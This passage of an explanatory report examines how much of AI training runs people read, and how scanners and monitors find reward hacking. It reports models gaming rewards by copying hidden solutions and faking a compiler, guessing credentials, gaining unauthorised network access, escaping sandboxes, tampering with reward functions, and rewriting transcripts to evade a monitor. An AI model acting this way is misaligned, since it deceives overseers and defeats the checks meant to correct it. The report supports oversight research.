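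Anthropic then audited every environment in its computer-use mix. Around half either rewarded hacking or left an accessible way to do it, and Anthropic removed them from future runs until it could improve them. During the April freeze, it had flagged about 10% of all environments, but the two audits may have used different criteria.

Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts people had read before they noticed the guessing. At the overall rate of 0.43%, 300 random transcripts would contain one or two clear cases of credential misuse. Someone who read only computer-use transcripts would probably have found one sooner.

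### The search of 481 million transcripts

In September 2026, Anthropic published a much larger total when it described searching about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. This isn't the number of episodes in a run, because the collection included reinforcement learning environments but also many evaluations, sub-agent logs and all transcripts from the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities.

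The first stage checked the 481 million transcripts only for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, or about 1.9%, which Claude reviewed in the second stage. A transcript in which the model cheated on a mathematics problem without using the internet could therefore have passed the first stage unnoticed.

Even the flagged transcripts were far too many for people to read. Assuming 8,000 tokens each, reading all 9.2 million would take about 3.9 million hours, or roughly 2,600 person-years.

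The search also showed that a developer can overlook part of its own collection. Anthropic had first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Anthropic discovered this in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and found a fourth incident among them. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

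The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model. Anthropic's detailed analysis covers the six runs in the first three incidents. In July, Anthropic concluded that these incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude repeatedly wrote that the internet it could see was simulated. Anthropic then studied the reasoning more closely, reran the models from different points and examined their internal activity, and concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. Anthropic had inspected the transcripts before reaching its first conclusion, so even a transcript that someone has read may take much more work to understand.

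### Human checks by open developers

Developers who publish their training settings can also leave out how many training episodes people read.

DeepSeek prepared R1 for reinforcement learning by having it imitate several thousand worked answers, called "cold-start" data, selected for being correct and readable. DeepSeek says people rewrote some of the model's reasoning in a more natural style, a language model produced more examples in that style, and people checked the results. These checks covered only the cold-start data, so they don't show how many of R1's reinforcement learning episodes people read.

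For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI supplemented benchmark scores with qualitative tests of checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Such tests can reveal problems in a model's answers that the scores don't show. But testing a checkpoint doesn't involve reviewing the episodes that produced it, so an odd strategy that earned reward on a training task might never appear in the tests.

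Episode counts are available for R1-Zero and estimates for Olmo 3, but there is no count of the episodes people read, so the share can't be calculated. Anthropic gives a rough count of transcripts read but not the size of the run, so its share can't be calculated either.

### What the missing total could be

If the "several hundred thousand" transcripts in Anthropic's sample for Mythos Preview means 300,000 or more, training must have produced at least that many. The table compares this minimum with a run the size of R1-Zero's and one ten times larger. It assumes that every transcript in the manual count came from training and that someone read it in full, so the shares for human reading are probably too high.

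| Transcripts | Run of 300,000 | Run of 5.3 million | Run of 53 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 read by people | 0.17% | 0.009% | 0.0009% |
| 5,000 read by people | 1.7% | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| 300,000 screened by machine | 100% | 5.6% | 0.6% |

So even if people read 5,000 training transcripts for Mythos Preview, they read at most about 1.7% of the total. The true share is probably much lower, because Anthropic describes the screened transcripts as a sample.

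The same limit can't be calculated for Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic doesn't give the size of its training sample. If people read 500 of its training transcripts and the run was as large as R1-Zero's, they read about one transcript in 10,600.

The later card that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 may not help. It again has a section on reward hacking during training, but the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the card's summary of how Anthropic trained the model and those in earlier cards.

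### The case for targeted review

Reading a small share of transcripts is reasonable if machine screening can find the ones that matter. At a rate of 0.01%, a sample of 300,000 transcripts would contain about 30 successful network bypasses. If transcripts averaged 32,212 tokens, one person could read those 30 in about 51 hours, but would need about 508,000 hours to read the whole sample. These figures don't show how often screening flags the right transcripts.

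Concentrating on environments may also make sense, because a flaw in one can affect every episode that uses it. A person who recognises the flaw may not need to read many more episodes. In the computer-use audit, for example, a problem found by reading led Anthropic to check every environment of that kind.

Anthropic tested how much such flaws matter by training a model on 80 real environments that the company knew were vulnerable to reward hacking. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox (the isolated system it was supposed to stay in) and attack other simulated systems. It would also tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This supports having people look for flawed environments, though the experiment used only flawed ones and a normal run would contain a mixture.

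Anthropic also argues that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of investigations. It was discussing its automated tests, but the same is true of reading transcripts. If a behaviour occurs once in 10 million episodes, someone who read 5,000 transcripts instead of 500 would still almost certainly miss it.

### Why outsiders can't check the numbers

Outsiders can't tell whether the hundreds of transcripts were a random sample, whether people read them to the end, or how many came from training. All three matter more to the share read than whether there were 300 transcripts or 900.

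As an internal check, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many of the company's internal messages and asked it to compare them with a near-final draft of the Mythos 5.1 assessment. Mythos 5 found the draft accurate, and the figures it checked matched the underlying data. It had reservations about which findings the draft included, and noted, for example, that two observations related to an incident in outside testing appeared only in aggregate. Anthropic agreed with the broad conclusions and replied that it needed other organisations' permission to describe those observations. The review is useful for catching errors, but Anthropic chose the reviewer and the material it could see.

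Outside reviewers usually have less information. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the reporting in Anthropic's June 2026 card for those models with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were and did not test the models. Reviewers working only from documents can notice that a sample size is missing but can't recover it.

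A published percentage can also be hard to interpret. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic reports that 43% of transcripts from its automated behavioural audit scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness (the model recognising that it is being tested), up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) argues that confusing wording and incomplete results leave its prevalence unclear, and that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour. These transcripts come from tests, but rates from training are similarly hard to interpret when they lack sample sizes.

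Unlike some critics, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises Anthropic for publishing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information in its August 2026 report on the risks of its models. Mowshowitz found the report moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders can't check that assumption from the report alone.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, is more critical of Anthropic's processes. The error that exposed the reasoning of three models, including Opus 4.6, to automated graders went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that an earlier error had already exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding that one.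 ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.)

Reading more transcripts might not have revealed this error, because a transcript may not show which parts of it the grader received. But the error could make transcripts less informative, since rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can teach it to hide what it is doing. Anthropic says it tries to avoid such training for this reason and has since added technical safeguards against it.

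Access to transcripts would allow a stronger check. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four cybersecurity incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. METR could then test Anthropic's account of the incidents. But the agreement concerns evaluation incidents, and the investigation wouldn't by itself establish how many training transcripts Anthropic's staff read.

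## Whether the share of transcripts is the right measure

Ten people reading throughout R1-Zero's training would have finished 0.03% of its transcripts, but that figure may understate how much they would learn. The model attempted each question about 26 times, so transcripts often overlap, and readers can choose the ones most likely to matter. Both reduce how much a team needs to read, especially to find flaws that affect a whole environment. They help less with finding rare behaviour, and some problems don't appear in any transcript.

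### Reading by question or by environment

R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes cover about 208,000 distinct questions (derived). Reading one transcript per question, at 25 minutes each, would take about 58 person-years, compared with about 1,500 for reading them all. If DeepSeek used only the 88,000 questions it describes, 25 person-years would be enough. The ten readers could have covered up to 0.75% of the 208,000 questions during the run.

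The point in the run at which each transcript was produced also matters. The run made 1.6 passes in 10,400 steps, so one pass took 6,500 steps. If the program finished the first pass before starting the second, someone who read every transcript from the first pass would see nothing from the last 3,900 steps, which include the whole period after DeepSeek doubled the length limit.

Counting by environment reduces the reading much further, since a few transcripts can reveal a flaw that all of an environment's tasks share. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's report on a later model, describes 1,827 environments that an AI agent built automatically, with 4,417 tasks in total. Reading three transcripts from each environment would take about six person-years, assuming 32,212 tokens per transcript, the figure used earlier for agents.

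Some runs use far fewer environments. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, used 147 environments and 30,509 distinct tasks to train a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of up to nine agents. One person could read three transcripts from each environment in about six months, assuming the same transcript length.

| What the team reads | Transcripts | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
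| R1-Zero, every episode | 5,324,800 | about 1,500 |
| R1-Zero, one per question | 208,000 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, one per agent task | 85,267 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, three per automatically built environment | 5,481 | 6 |
| Avalon-M1, one per task | 30,509 | 34 |
| Avalon-M1, three per environment | 441 | 0.5 |

The reading times for the two later models are rough estimates because they are based on the transcript length from a different run. Avalon's transcripts were probably longer, since several agents worked on most tasks.

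The number of environments also depends on what counts as one. DeepSeek built "tens of thousands" more for fixing software bugs, each based on a real bug report and with its own code and tests. If each of its 24,667 code tasks has a separate environment, reading three transcripts from each would take 83 person-years.

If a team treats all the bug-fixing tasks as one environment and reads only a few transcripts, it might miss a flaw that affects only some of the tasks. Zarov and colleagues found that in 519 of a published set of 2,698 coding tasks, the finished solution was still in the code repository that the model was working in. A reader who picked three of these tasks at random would have had about a 47% chance (derived) of picking at least one with the flaw, and would have noticed it only if the model had found the solution.

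### Attempts at the same task can differ

One transcript per question would be enough if all attempts at a question were alike. They do tend to be similar in length, and Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the same problem takes about the same amount of reasoning each time.

An honest solution and one copied from a hidden file can both be 6,000 tokens long, so similar lengths don't show that the model solved the problem the same way each time.

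Training also favours tasks on which the model's attempts get different scores, because a group of attempts with identical scores teaches it nothing. *MintAct* (2026), which trains an agent to operate computers, describes sampling eight attempts per task and keeping tasks with both successes and failures, preferably about half of each. A person who read only one attempt at such a task would see either a success or a failure, and would miss the contrast that the model learns from.

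A random sample of attempts is even less likely to include a success when the task is very hard. DeepSeek kept automatically built tasks if the model could solve them at least once in 100 attempts. At that minimum rate, three random attempts have a 3% chance of including a success. Yet training reinforces the rare success, and that is the attempt a reader would need to check for cheating.

Avalon-M1 provides direct evidence that a model's behavior can vary between episodes in the same environment. In one set of bug-fixing tasks, the model could find the official fix in the repository's history. After the team removed that history, the model downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 episodes. Those episodes scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. Someone reading one of the 66 transcripts at random would have had a 36% chance of seeing this shortcut, and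 someone reading three would have had a 75% chance of seeing it at least once (derived).

### The number read matters more than the share

The chance of finding a behaviour by random reading depends on how many transcripts people read, and hardly at all on the size of the run. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of episodes, n random transcripts have a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of including at least one case. Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in 0.01%. With 1,570 transcripts, the chance of finding a behaviour is about 54% at the first rate and 15% at the second. These figures assume that readers recognise every case they read. If they recognise only 80%, the chances fall to 47% and 12%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) uses this cautious assumption to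 plan sample sizes. Even with perfect recognition, a 95% chance of finding the rarer behaviour requires reading about 30,000 transcripts, which would take more than eight person-years.

### Choosing what to read

Readers can improve those odds by choosing episodes based on what they already know about them, such as score, length and errors. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the model may have found an unintended shortcut. They also suggest looking at tasks whose scores vary a lot between attempts, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

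Zarov and colleagues used this kind of selection during training. Every one to three days, they ran scripts over 10,000 to 100,000 episodes to look for signs of trouble, such as commands that read the grader's files. They also reconstructed the files the model had produced in the three highest-scoring episodes in each environment and checked what those files did, which avoids reading hours of transcript.

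High scores pointed to some unusual cheating. In one environment, the model had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. One agent instead used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the test programs and stored them in a table. That agent scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. Someone reading transcripts at random could easily have missed the cheating.

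Scripts can sometimes find a problem from the scores alone. In another environment, 53 of 225 episodes ended with the same score, because printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest attempt's score. Over the run, the team made 305 code fixes across 114 environments. It had audited the environments before training, so many of these problems appeared only once the model was trying to score highly.

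Reading the highest-scoring transcripts is a good way to find cheating that works, but it misses cheating that fails. It also gives little evidence of how common a behaviour is, because the sample is deliberately unrepresentative.

Another method is to compare groups of transcripts and read what is unusual in one of them. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a tool that does this in four steps:

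1. It splits each transcript into actions, each of which is one tool call.
2. A language model summarises each action without the details of the task.
3. The program arranges the summaries on a map, with similar actions close together.
4. It highlights areas where one group has more actions than the others, and a person opens a few of them.

The groups can be different models on the same tasks, or one model on different tasks. On Commit0, a coding benchmark, the tool highlighted actions in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 looked through the repository's history. The model was copying the code it was supposed to write. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%.

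Zhong and colleagues tested how quickly the tool leads a reader to a known exploit in three collections with more than 63,000 actions in total. On average, the first clear case was among the first four actions the tool suggested. Finding one by random selection took 6, 29 and 91 actions in the three collections, so the tool reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23.

These exploits were fairly common, since a reader could find one among 100 random actions. The test doesn't show how well the method works for behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of episodes. The method also relies on the groups behaving differently. All the production Claude models that Anthropic tested guessed login credentials, for example, so comparing them with one another wouldn't have made the guessing stand out.

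### How well AI screening matches human judgement

An AI model can read every transcript in a run and pass the suspicious ones to people, but this is useful only if it flags the right ones. Mohl and colleagues tested this with scanners, which here are AI models prompted to look for one kind of problem. They looked for flaws in benchmarks for AI agents:

- Ground truth access means that the model could find the answer without doing the task.
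- Tool failure means that broken software stopped the model from succeeding.
- Guessing vulnerability means that the model could pass by guessing.
- Answer format ambiguity means that unclear instructions could make a correct answer fail.

The team developed the scanners on one set of transcripts and tested them on another. Five people and the scanners graded transcripts on the same scale, from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a flaw that affects whether the model passes). The five graders reviewed 742 test transcripts. They included many that the scanners had flagged, because flaws were rare, and then weighted the results to correct for this.

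In the table, a grade of 2 or 3 counts as a flag. The last column gives the F1 score, which is close to 1 only if a scanner finds most of the flawed transcripts and most of its flags are right.

| Flaw | Scanner model | Flawed transcripts flagged | Other transcripts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% | 0.50 |
| Ground truth access | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% | 0.50 |
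| Answer format ambiguity | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 3% | 0.30 |
| Answer format ambiguity | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 11% | 0.37 |
| Guessing vulnerability | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 14% | 0.74 |
| Guessing vulnerability | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 6% | 0.54 |
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 11% | 0.27 |
| Tool failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 8% | 0.14 |

Sonnet's tool-failure scanner missed about five in six of the flawed transcripts, and its grades barely tracked those of the human graders. Mohl and colleagues suggest that the scanners lacked context. An agent's commands often fail, and a scanner can't always distinguish failures that the benchmark's designers intended from those they didn't. One benchmark leaves out software packages so that the agent has to install them, and the scanners flagged the missing packages as a fault.

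The scanners found things that people might have missed, such as an agent using a secret key that it apparently remembered from its training data. But the comparison may make the scanners look better than they are, because the human graders could see the scanners' output when they graded the test transcripts. The graders can also make mistakes, especially with long transcripts full of code.

These results may not carry over to training. The scanners looked for flaws in tests, and Mohl and colleagues didn't try to maximize the scanners' performance. Ground truth access is the closest of the four to the cheating that developers look for in training, and the better scanner for it missed 30% of cases.

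In other studies, people read a small sample and AI models read the rest. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million exchanges with ChatGPT. Each of them reviewed 100 conversations by hand to decide which kinds of failure to look for. Two AI models then refined the labelling instructions on 1,000 conversations and labelled 10,000 as a test of how often they agreed. Finally, one of the models labelled 100,000, at least 500 for every conversation the two researchers had reviewed in that first step.

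The two models agreed in 94% of conversations on whether there was a failure and whether the user showed any sign of it. That figure doesn't measure how often a person would have agreed with either model. When the models judged the conversations directly, they agreed on 86%. Agreement rose to 94% only when both worked from the same short report on each conversation, which listed signals that AI models had already found in it. Some of the increase may come from giving them the same simplified information.

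Potts and Sudhof also used labelling models that were much more capable than the 2023 and 2024 models in the conversations, an advantage that a developer training its best model usually lacks. Anthropic, for example, used Opus 4.6 to screen transcripts from Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model.

### The reading that screening leaves

Even an accurate scanner can leave people with a lot to read. If it wrongly flagged 1% of R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes, people would have about 53,000 false alarms to check, which would take 15 person-years. Mohl and colleagues' scanners had false-alarm rates of 3% to 16%, and at those rates the checking would take between 45 and 239 person-years.

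Most of the flags would also be wrong if the behaviour were rare. A behaviour found in 0.01% of episodes would occur about 530 times in a run of this size. Even if the scanner caught every case, only about one flag in 100 would be correct.

A team doesn't have to check every flag, though. It could read 1,000 at random in about 420 hours and expect to find ten real cases. It could also group the flags by environment and read a few from each, since one confirmed flaw may explain many flags. A second, more careful scanner could further reduce the number of flags to read, as in Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts.

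A scanner meant to find flawed environments can miss many individual cases and still be useful. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a test of a key part of the monitoring system the company used while training Mythos Preview. For about 90% of the reward hacks tested, the monitor detected the hack often enough to rate it as a severe issue. It was less reliable when a model did only the part of a task that would be graded, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

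Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts to make the hacks harder to detect. None of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe issue after one attempt, but about 40% did after up to ten rounds of rewriting in which the model could see the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers the ten-round test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against this monitor.

A test on known hacks can't show how a monitor would handle a new one. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent's search of a repository's history for the official solution. The model described the search as "a routine investigation step", and identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the hack. A person who finds a new hack in a handful of transcripts can therefore improve the screening of millions by telling the monitor what to look for.

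### An error that transcripts don't show

The technical error that exposed models' reasoning to the code that assigns rewards affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. Those episodes came from environments for using a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks.

The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview and says it is unsure how much the error changed that model's reasoning.

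Among 1,570 random transcripts, about 126 would have come from episodes affected by this error (derived). But an affected transcript could look normal, so even reading all of them might not have revealed the problem.

The error was visible in the text that the reward code received. Redwood Research argues that checking 100 random examples of that text would probably have revealed it, if the person checking knew that the reasoning shouldn't be there. With 8% of episodes affected, 100 random examples would include about eight affected ones on average, and almost certainly at least one (derived). Redwood guesses that this check would have taken a few hours when the error affected the earlier models, though it acknowledges that it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic.

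Even this check would probably have missed the earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6's training, which affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes. The affected episodes were concentrated near the end of training, so Redwood suggests checking that period more closely. It also proposes a test that changes only the model's reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the reward changes. That test could cover many episodes without anyone reading them.
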